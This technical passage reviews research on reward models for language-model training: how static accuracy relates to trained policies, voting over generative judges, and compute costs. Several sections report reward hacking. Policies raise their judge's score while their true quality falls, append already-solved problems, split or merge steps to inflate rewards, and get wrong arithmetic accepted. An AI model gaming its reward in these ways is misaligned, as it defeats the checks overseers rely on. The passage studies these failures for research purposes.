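For best-of-n, the most informative test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, which moves the policy further from its starting point, they compared one of the best answers with a middling one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise argues that disagreement between the proxy and gold reward models on high-scoring answers affects optimization more than one would infer from average scores. A benchmark whose rejected answers are plainly bad can therefore miss the errors that matter most late in training.

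Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model's only fault were independent noise. Suppose true quality and noise are both normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$. On average, a fixed share $s$ of any gain in the proxy reward is then a real gain, and this share determines the accuracy $A$:

$$s = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}.$$

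An accuracy of 70 per cent corresponds to a share of 0.35, and 80 per cent to 0.65. In this idealized case, a developer would need to know only the static accuracy, and averaging judgments would improve both the accuracy and the reward.

The experimental results did not closely match the formula. With one model as the gold reward, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent noise alone does not explain these results, and shared error is one possible cause.

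### How the choice of test pairs changes the prediction

A weak correlation can also be the fault of the test set. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied this in mathematics, where a correct final answer can serve as the gold standard. They scored 14 reward models by how far the proxy reward departs from the gold reward during best-of-n selection:

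$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the fitted curves of gold and proxy reward, and $k$ is the furthest point of the optimization. A value of zero means the curves coincide. The measure predicted how well policies did under both best-of-n and PPO, with an $r^2$ (the share of variance that a straight-line fit explains) above 0.7 for PPO. But it takes a lot of compute, because each reward model has to score 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems.

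Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a test that takes little compute and would predict γ. They tried 16 designs, all based on the same problems. The table shows six of them, with results for a 7-billion-parameter policy specialized in mathematics. In designs with several solutions, every correct one must score higher than every incorrect one.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | $r^2$ with γ |
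|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.03 |
| One reworded by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.18 |
| One reworded by GPT-4o | Three from GPT-4o, differing in style | 0.21 |
| One reworded by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One reworded by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

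The first row covers the design of the mathematics pairs in Reward Bench. The human solutions average 219 tokens, because people skip steps, while GPT-4o's rewordings average 407. The incorrect GPT-4 solutions are also wordy, so a reward model can tell them from the human solutions by length alone.

These results weaken the strongest form of the third view. Static accuracy can be informative if the test contains several answers that come from varied sources and differ mainly in correctness. PPE's checkable tasks meet part of this standard, since the correct and incorrect answers in each pair come from the same language model. Summing judgments helped DeepSeek-GRM least on these tasks.

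The designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One with an $r^2$ near 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for PPO, while another design exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO benefits more from a steady signal across many answers than from strictly correct rankings. They also had the advantage of working on a subject with clear right answers. When they extended the work to safety, where a language model had to judge the policy's answers, the $r^2$ was no longer significant.

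### Weaker links under reinforcement learning

Tests on general tasks have also found that accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts the results of reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark track best-of-n results well, but under PPO they only helped to identify poor reward models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. DeepSeek-GRM's gain of about three points from sampling could therefore easily fail to improve a PPO-trained policy, although the benchmarks are different.

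Alibaba's developers have reported this problem from their own work on the Qwen2.5 models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives results on Reward Bench, RMB and PPE, the benchmarks behind DeepSeek-GRM's overall score. It then states that a reward model's score on current benchmarks does not accurately predict the performance of models trained with it.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. They repeated every run three times and used a separate reward model as the gold reward. The rank correlation between accuracy on fixed comparisons and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4, and for some policies it was negative.

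Their theory starts from how strongly training pushes the policy towards an answer. In a simplified model where answers do not influence one another, the push on answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward, and $V$ the policy's average reward. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 20 per cent, and everything else is worth −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push is then 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one, about 18 times as strong. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time.

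If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, training would reinforce only the best answer. A static test would count that score as a mistake whenever the mediocre answer was compared with a bad one, yet it would speed up training. Other mistakes make little difference. For example, if the reward model misranks two answers that both score below the policy's average, the policy still moves away from both.

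Shang and colleagues built a modified accuracy measure that ignores these harmless mistakes. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were also below 0.4. The theory implies that some of the benchmark gain from sampling more judgments may have no effect on training, because the extra judgments also correct confusions between answers the policy is already becoming less likely to produce.

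All these studies compare different reward models, which vary in more than their accuracy. Taking more samples from one model does not change its weights or its usual preferences. A correlation across models therefore cannot establish whether voting over one model's samples improves the trained policy. The most relevant evidence comes from generative judges.

### Training policies on generative judges

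Raychev and colleagues compared creative-writing judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. Their data came from LitBench, which pairs Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to act as the gold evaluator, and it agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. They then used it to label almost 22,000 further pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those labels, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

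Supervised fine-tuning trained the direct judges to output the gold evaluator's choice. GRPO trained the reasoning judges by rewarding them for reaching the same choice after writing out an argument. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. At 4 billion parameters, GRPO raised accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent, while training the model to imitate the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised it only to 64.7.

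The researchers then used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. DPO begins with the same goal as reinforcement learning, a high reward with a KL penalty of weight β for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a given reward $r$, the ideal policy satisfies

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

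The last term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that needs only the judge's choice between a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

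Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, as in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. In online DPO, the current policy generates two new answers to each prompt, the judge picks one, and training on that choice changes the policy before it generates the next pair. The judge therefore assesses answers that its earlier verdicts helped shape. Raychev and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the verdicts cancelled out.

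They saved the policy's stories every ten steps for about 460 steps, had the gold evaluator compare them, and summarized the results as Elo ratings. The table shows how far the best rating under a direct judge exceeded the best under a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the direct judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
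| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judges were less accurate on fixed pairs but trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for their lead lies entirely above zero. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. Averaging each run's five best ratings instead of taking the highest gave the same pattern, with a lead of 107 points.

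Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, with ratings falling by an average of 130 points from peak to end, against 60 with direct judges. One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size shows overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With the same reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked much earlier, at around step 130, perhaps because a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner.

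Another experiment compared versions of a single reasoning judge saved during its training. The version with 79.2 per cent static accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent. Both versions are reasoning judges, so differences between direct and reasoning judges cannot explain the result. It suggests that gaining the last few points of accuracy can make a judge's reward worse for training.

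Accuracy still mattered to some extent. Trained judges, both direct and reasoning, produced higher peaks than untrained ones. Increasing the judge's size also helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter direct judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak from 1488 to 1719. Reasoning judges improved less consistently with size, and the 8-billion-parameter version slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

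The DPO loss may help explain how a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Let Δ be the expression in its square brackets. Reversing a verdict changes the gradient by $\beta \nabla \Delta$, which depends on the particular pair of answers. Unrelated mistakes partly cancel over many updates, while recurring ones accumulate, but static accuracy counts both kinds equally. Raychev and colleagues did not measure the gradients, so this is only a possible explanation.

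### How far the reversal can be trusted

The direct judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so the difference in results could come from the training method, the reasoning, or both. Chen and colleagues found on HelpSteer3 that reinforcement learning on the verdict alone can make a judge's reasons less sound. That would fit the results even if written reasoning itself were not the problem.

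The gold evaluator may also favour policies trained by direct judges. Like those judges, it answers directly, belongs to the Qwen3 family, and was trained by supervised fine-tuning. On unfamiliar stories, these models may share preferences that the reasoning judges lack. A policy trained by a direct judge would then score well with the gold evaluator without writing better stories. Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the gold evaluator with the model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training, to see whether it reverts to that model's preferences.

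A second evaluator, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies' peaks. It preferred the story from the policy trained with the direct judge in 42 pairs, or 52.5 per cent, with an interval of 42 to 63 per cent. Those 42 comprised 17 of the 40 pairs where the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of the 40 where they had 14 billion. These results neither confirm the advantage nor rule it out.

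High gold ratings did not guarantee varied writing either. When a direct judge with 4 billion parameters trained a policy of the same size, 94 per cent of the stories at the policy's peak opened with the same line. The gold evaluator compares single stories, so it cannot detect this repetition, which would be obvious to anyone who read many of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their experiments, which measure the gap between a reward model and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

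Each curve also comes from a single training run, and the intervals in the table reflect only the choice of story comparisons. *Why2Speak* (2026), which compared reward objectives on another task, reports that repeated runs with the same objective could differ by more than the objectives did. The ratings here also fluctuated during training, and the policy trained by an untrained reasoning judge went from 414 to 542 points in ten steps. The overall pattern held in seven of eight settings, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but any one gap could change if the researchers repeated the run.

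The experiment covered only one learned evaluator and one kind of writing, but in that setting, choosing between judges by their accuracy on fixed comparisons would usually have meant choosing the one that trained the worse policy.

### The voted reward that nobody optimized

Raychev and colleagues trained policies only on single judgments for each order of the answers, never on votes. This is the most important gap in the evidence on sampled judgments. Voting might have improved the reasoning judges' poor results.

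There are reasons to doubt that voting would have closed the gap. If a judge with 83.2 per cent accuracy made independent mistakes on every pair, a majority of five would be right about 96 per cent of the time. Voting over 5 or 16 judgments improved accuracy on fixed pairs only modestly, so many of the mistakes must recur from sample to sample. Discarding contradictory verdicts also provides some of the benefit of voting. If mistakes were independent, it would remove 28 per cent of the pairs and leave about 96 per cent of the rest correctly labelled.

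The falling gold ratings support the same conclusion. If the noise were independent and normally distributed, as Gao and colleagues considered, the gold reward would never fall. The 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating fell by about 300 points while its own judge rated it higher and higher, which is hard to explain by random mistakes alone.

Voting would still have made the labels on close pairs more consistent, and fewer contradictory verdicts would have left more pairs to train on. It might have delayed or raised the peak, even if the decline still followed. But it could also have made the judge's recurring preferences easier for the policy to learn. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would have to train the same policy with the same judge, using one vote in some runs and many in others, and repeat each run several times.

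## Policies trained on generative rewards, and the cost of sampling them

Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with DeepSeek-GRM and left that to future work. No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy with different numbers of judgments per answer while tracking a separate gold measure. The available evidence comes from training runs that each used one fixed method of judging answers. These runs give some idea of which errors a policy exploits, and in one set of them the reward contained no sampling noise.

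### DeepSeek's own models

DeepSeek used voted judgments in training before it published DeepSeek-GRM. According to its December 2024 report on the language model DeepSeek-V3, the model judged answers to open-ended questions by voting, and the verdicts served as feedback for its own training. Voting over six judgments raised V3's accuracy on Reward Bench from 87.0 to 89.6 per cent. This benchmark tests judgments on a fixed set of answers, so the result does not show how V3 would have turned out if it had been trained with one judgment per answer.

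DeepSeek (2026) dropped scalar reward models in its V4 models. For tasks that are hard to verify, it uses a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to write and score answers jointly. DeepSeek calls the scores "highly robust" and says the method needs few human annotations, but in that passage it gives no measurement of robustness and does not state how many judgments it takes per answer.

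When one network serves as both policy and judge, the judge can improve along with the policy, unlike a frozen reward model. But the answers and judgments then draw on the same knowledge. If the network has learned a wrong date, it will tend to write that date in its answers and accept it when judging them. Voting would not remove the mistake, because it would recur in most samples, and a rubric would help only if it mentioned the date.

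DeepSeek's choice suggests that generative rewards are practical for training a very large model. It says little about the value of extra votes.

### Voting before training instead of during it

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used their extra compute earlier, to combine many judgments into training labels. They trained a process reward model on the labels and then used it during reinforcement learning. This kind of model judges every step of a solution as well as its final answer.

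They started with 8,000 mathematics problems. A 14-billion-parameter language model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, marking every step as correct or incorrect. The researchers then took a majority vote on each step separately. If the 16 checks of a three-step solution split 16 to 0 in favour of the first step, 11 to 5 in favour of the second and 13 to 3 against the third, the consensus is correct, correct, incorrect. A randomly chosen check with exactly this pattern becomes the training example.

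Rahman and colleagues trained two reward models on the about 63,000 examples that remained after filtering, one that gives only verdicts and another that explains its verdict on each step. They tested both on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step or recognize that there is none. The F1 scores below balance accuracy on correct solutions against accuracy on flawed ones.

| Source of the training labels | Verdicts only | With explanations |
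|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Checks that see the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting did better than showing the checker the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain this by the checker's tendency to accept flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and to reject sound ones when it was wrong. On 788 steps that they labelled by hand, the voted labels agreed with theirs 89 per cent of the time, and labels from a single check 76 per cent. Voting therefore removed more than half of the disagreement, so much of the error in checking individual steps of mathematics was evidently random. For DeepSeek-GRM, summing 32 judgments removed only about a tenth of the errors.

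Voting also helped without a large checker, raising the F1 score from 61.8 to 65.1 when the checker had 14 billion parameters, the same as the reward model.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. The reward was 1 if the reward model accepted the solution and its format was valid, and 0 otherwise. The policy trained with the explaining reward model averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, up from 34.5 before reinforcement learning. A policy rewarded for correct final answers averaged 43.9. Random rewards brought no improvement, so the training procedure alone does not account for the gain.

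The learned reward surprisingly beat the ground truth, but there are reasons for caution. Its lead on each of the two AIME competitions was 3.3 points, which is one problem out of 30. One of the two rewards also assessed the reasoning and enforced a strict format, so their source was not the only difference between them. The learned reward is ahead in both the paper's text and its table, but the two disagree on three of the benchmarks: the text gives averages of 41.1 and 38.0, while the results in the table average 45.1 and 42.4.

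The main limitation in judging the effect of voting is that every policy was trained with a reward model built from 16-vote labels. Without a comparison to a reward model built from single checks, nobody can tell how much of the policy's gain came from the votes.

The two reward models are another example of higher static accuracy not leading to a better policy. The version with explanations scored 1.8 points lower on ProcessBench, but its policy averaged 47.4 per cent against 44.1 for the other. This differs from the creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, where judges that answered directly usually trained better policies than those that gave explanations.

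### How the policies exploited the reward

Rahman and colleagues found three exploits during training. In the worst, which appeared before they added the format rules, the policy learned to end its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model then scored the attached problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Extra votes would probably not have helped, because the reward model was scoring the wrong solution, and that solution gave no grounds for a lower score. Requiring one final answer with nothing after it did help.

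The other two exploits came from attempts to reward individual steps. One version of the reward was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are marked correct and $y$ is 1 if the reward model accepts the whole solution. A rejected solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30. If the policy splits its easy steps until 19 out of 20 are correct, the same failed solution earns 0.38. The policy learned to do this, and breaking simple operations into many small steps became a way to raise its reward.

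Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy learned to put entire solutions into a single step, which then received the full amount. In both cases the fault was in the reward formula, so the reward would be wrong even if the reward model judged every step correctly, and sampling more votes cannot fix it.

Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward based on agreement among the policy's own solutions. For each problem, they treated the most common of 16 final answers as correct. Training initially worked about as well as it did with ground-truth answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to write identical wrong answers. They conclude that extra inference compute is good for making training labels but unstable as a reward computed during training.

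That goes further than their experiment, in which the policy produced the votes and so could raise its reward by changing them. With a frozen reward model, the policy controls only the answers being judged, so voting over the judgments might be much more stable. DeepSeek-V4 falls somewhere in between, since training its policy also changes the judge.

### A reward without sampling noise

Wang's (2026) experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* comes close to showing what unlimited votes would do, although it was not designed to test voting. He trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. A frozen language model read each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and had to reply Yes or No when asked whether the final answer was right.

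Wang did not sample the reply. He took the judge's probabilities for the two words and computed

$$G = \log \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}, \qquad r = \sigma(aG + b),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted before training. If he had sampled the reply many times instead, the share of Yes votes would have approached $\sigma(G)$. The reward $r$ rises and falls with this share, so it ranks answers exactly as an endless vote would. Random error is gone, and whatever the policy exploits must be shared error.

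The table shows results with Qwen2.5 judges after 150 steps, on 200 problems that Wang kept out of training. The last two rows are control runs that rewarded the policy only for correct answers.

| Judge | Policy | Accepted, start (%) | Accepted, end (%) | Correct, start (%) | Correct, end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 68 | 100 | 33 | 9 |
| 3B | 0.5B | 57 | 91 | 33 | 25 |
| 7B | 0.5B | 47 | 58 | 33 | 33 |
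| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78 | 99 | 61 | 43 |
| 3B | 1.5B | 69 | 90 | 61 | 59 |
| 7B | 1.5B | 66 | 78 | 61 | 61 |
| None (correct answers) | 0.5B | – | – | 33 | 32 |
| None (correct answers) | 1.5B | – | – | 61 | 65 |

Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and policy, including judges from the Llama and OLMo families. The judge accepted more answers in all 11 combinations where he recorded acceptance, but average accuracy never rose by more than four points at any stage. The judge caused the larger policy's flat results, since rewarding correct answers instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6) on a bigger set of 500 problems. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points in this control, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat results may be due to the training recipe.

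The wrong answers that the judges scored highly were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy set up the sum correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge scored the answer 0.82 out of 1.

The training logs would not have clearly shown that the judge was faulty. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's sampled answers had risen by 23 points. When the policy always took the most likely token, its accuracy had changed by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The policy was giving its usual answer more consistently but had not clearly become better at arithmetic. The runs with a correct reward showed the same pattern at that point.

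To measure how badly a judge was fooled, Wang took the share of wrong answers it accepted, $F$, and compared it with the share before training, $F_0$:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

An $h$ of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the judge now accepts every wrong answer. Late in training, $h$ was lower for judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations. Static accuracy was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to $h$. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge started with similar ROC-AUC scores (0.84 and 0.83) but ended with $h$ values of 0.67 and 0.85.

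Wang asks in the title whether the speed of exploitation depends on the judge itself or on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. In one planned comparison, the pair with the larger gap reached $h = 0.5$ after about 26 steps and the one with the smaller gap after about 90. This counts against the idea that a wide gap protects the judge, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

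The experiment is limited as evidence about DeepSeek-GRM. Its judges wrote no critiques, whereas a judge that works through the problem might notice in some samples that 5, 8 and 28 make 41, which would give voting some correct judgments to aggregate. The models were also small, each combination had only two to four runs, and no KL penalty restrained the policy. Wang discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. Even so, the runs show that removing all the sampling noise from a reward does not make it safe to optimize.

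### Policy gains with other generative judges

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports a more encouraging result. It trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on questions without using reference answers. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and RRM-32B compared each answer with four others chosen at random, picking the better one each time. The 32 results were converted into Elo ratings, which served as rewards. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of questions with known answers, improved steadily throughout training.

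Each answer took part in eight matches on average, so its reward combined several judgments, and the check was independent of the judge. Of the runs described here, this one comes closest to showing that a combined generative reward can remain reliable when a policy is trained against it. However, the developers did not report a run with fewer matches or with several votes per match. The judge was also much larger than the policy, and the questions had definite answers, even though the training did not use them.

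They also used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on preferences over 80,000 queries. The table shows the results on Arena-Hard.

| Source of the preferences | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 |
| RRM-7B | 53.8 |
| RRM-32B | 55.4 |

Training on preferences mattered much more than the choice of judge. Preferences from any of the three judges produced most of the improvement, and the gap between the two RRM models is within the margin of error.

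*Writing-Zero* (2025) is closer to SPCT in method. It trains a policy for creative writing with a pairwise generative reward model that writes its own principles and critiques. The paper reports stable training, but it tracks the policy's progress with scores from an evaluation reward model, which can favor the same qualities as the reward model used in training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. They kept the judge fixed and varied how it scored answers. For each criterion in a rubric, the judge either marked whether the answer met it or scored how well it did from 0 to 10. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies.

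With GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of two judges, the 0-to-10 scale produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. But the judge was less accurate on this scale in all four settings where Zhang and colleagues measured its accuracy. They attribute the better policies partly to the finer scores, which reduced ties between answers and so gave GRPO a learning signal from more groups.

Voting also makes scores finer-grained, so it might help a policy even where it doesn't improve accuracy. With the weaker, 3-billion-parameter judge, the finer scale won only three of eight comparisons, so finer scores apparently have to be informative to help. The final grader comes from the same family as the stronger judge and may share some of its preferences.

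Another of their findings casts some doubt on SPCT's practice of having the reward model write a critique before it scores. In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict first and its critique afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a faulty critique can mislead a weak judge. But this order also did better than a verdict alone in most settings, even though a critique written after the verdict cannot change it. This suggests that differences of this size are due in considerable part to the prompt or to chance.

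### What the votes cost

Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts with eight answers each, or 512 answers. The table shows how many judgments the reward model has to write.

| Method of judging | One vote | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|
| All eight answers together | 64 | 2,048 |
| Each answer alone | 512 | 16,384 |
| Every pair of answers | 1,792 | 57,344 |
| 32 matches per prompt, as for RRM | 2,048 | 65,536 |

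A scalar reward model would process each of the 512 answers once and generate no text. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and each judgment is 500, the policy generates about half a million tokens per step. A generative reward model that judges each answer separately, with 32 votes per answer, generates 8.2 million tokens, 16 times as many as the policy.

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the whole group together, which takes far less compute. The reduction is smaller than the table suggests, because judging eight answers at once requires a longer input and a longer critique. Joint judging also makes each answer's score depend on the others in its group, though this matters less for GRPO, which only compares answers within a group.

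Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "meets challenges in efficiency". The samples do not depend on each other, so a developer with enough processors can generate all 32 at once and wait only for the longest. Waiting time therefore need not be the main challenge, but the total computation still grows 32-fold and occupies processors that could be used for other work.

One alternative to sampling more votes is to sample more answers per prompt. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), raising the number of answers from 8 to 64 improved the policy's score from 0.17 to 0.65 on one task and from 0.53 to 0.62 on another. At 128 answers, the first score fell to 0.55 and the second rose to 0.64. The judge model's capacity limited how many answers the researchers could use, so extra votes would have meant fewer answers.

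A simplified calculation shows how to divide the budget. Let $\sigma_s$ be the spread of the answers' long-run average scores, which include shared error, and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the noise in one judgment. With $G$ answers and $k$ votes on each, the random variation in a policy update is roughly proportional to $(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k)/G$. The cost is $G(c_a + k c_j)$, where $c_a$ is the cost of writing an answer and $c_j$ that of one judgment. For a fixed budget, the variation is smallest at

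$$k = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{\sigma_s}\sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_j}}.$$

The earlier best-of-16 example had spreads of 1 for quality, 0.5 for shared error and 1.5 for noise. With those spreads, the best number of votes per answer is about 1.3 if generating an answer takes as much compute as a judgment, and about four if it takes ten times as much. Thirty-two votes would be best only if an answer took some 570 times as much compute as a judgment, which could happen when the policy runs for hours on a task but not when it writes a few paragraphs.

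The formula leaves out ties and the gains from finer scores, both of which are reasons to use a few more votes. It does not apply to best-of-n selection, where noise does not average out across a batch.

The same compute could instead go to a larger judge. Liu and colleagues report that sampling their 27-billion-parameter model improved benchmark accuracy more than moving to models of up to 671 billion parameters did. Wang's runs suggest the opposite for training. With the smaller policy, $h$ reached 0.82 under the 3-billion-parameter judge and 0.37 under the 7-billion-parameter one. More sampling from the smaller judge would not have closed that gap, because the reward already behaved like an unlimited vote. The larger judge takes only two or three times as much compute to run.

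Changes to the training algorithm can require even less compute. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a penalty on large gradients. On GSM8K, a policy trained with this penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge matched one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty. The first run took 84 minutes and the second took 88, so the penalty used up most of the time that the smaller judge saved.

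### Reusing principles and distilling votes

Developers can also reduce the compute needed for repeated judgments by generating the principles in advance and storing them with each prompt. The reward model then generates only the critique and scores. If principles make up 100 tokens of a 500-token judgment, this reduces the tokens generated per judgment by a fifth. DeepSeek-GRM normally bases its principles on both the query and the answers, so it would have to generate them from the query alone. This would also prevent the policy from influencing them. Storing only one set would remove the variety that is supposed to make sampling useful, but storing several sets per prompt and drawing a different one for each vote would preserve some of it.

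Distillation saves more computation. The developer samples many judgments of a fixed collection of answers, combines them, and trains a reward model to give the combined result in one attempt. *ScalePRM* does this with its voted labels. Checking each of 64,000 solutions 16 times took about a million calls, as many as 62 steps of policy training would need with 32 votes on each of 512 answers. After that, each answer in policy training needs only one judgment, however long the training lasts. For scores, a developer could train a scalar model on the average of 32 judgments, which would give fine-grained rewards without generating text.

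The distilled model learns the votes' consensus, including their shared errors, and adds errors of its own. It is also trained only on answers that existed when the votes took place. Rahman and colleagues collected their answers from a different model, before the policy began attaching solved problems to its answers, and the reward model gave the answers with these attachments the maximum score. Periodically repeating the vote on a sample of the policy's latest answers would keep the labels current, with a fraction of the computation needed to vote at every step.
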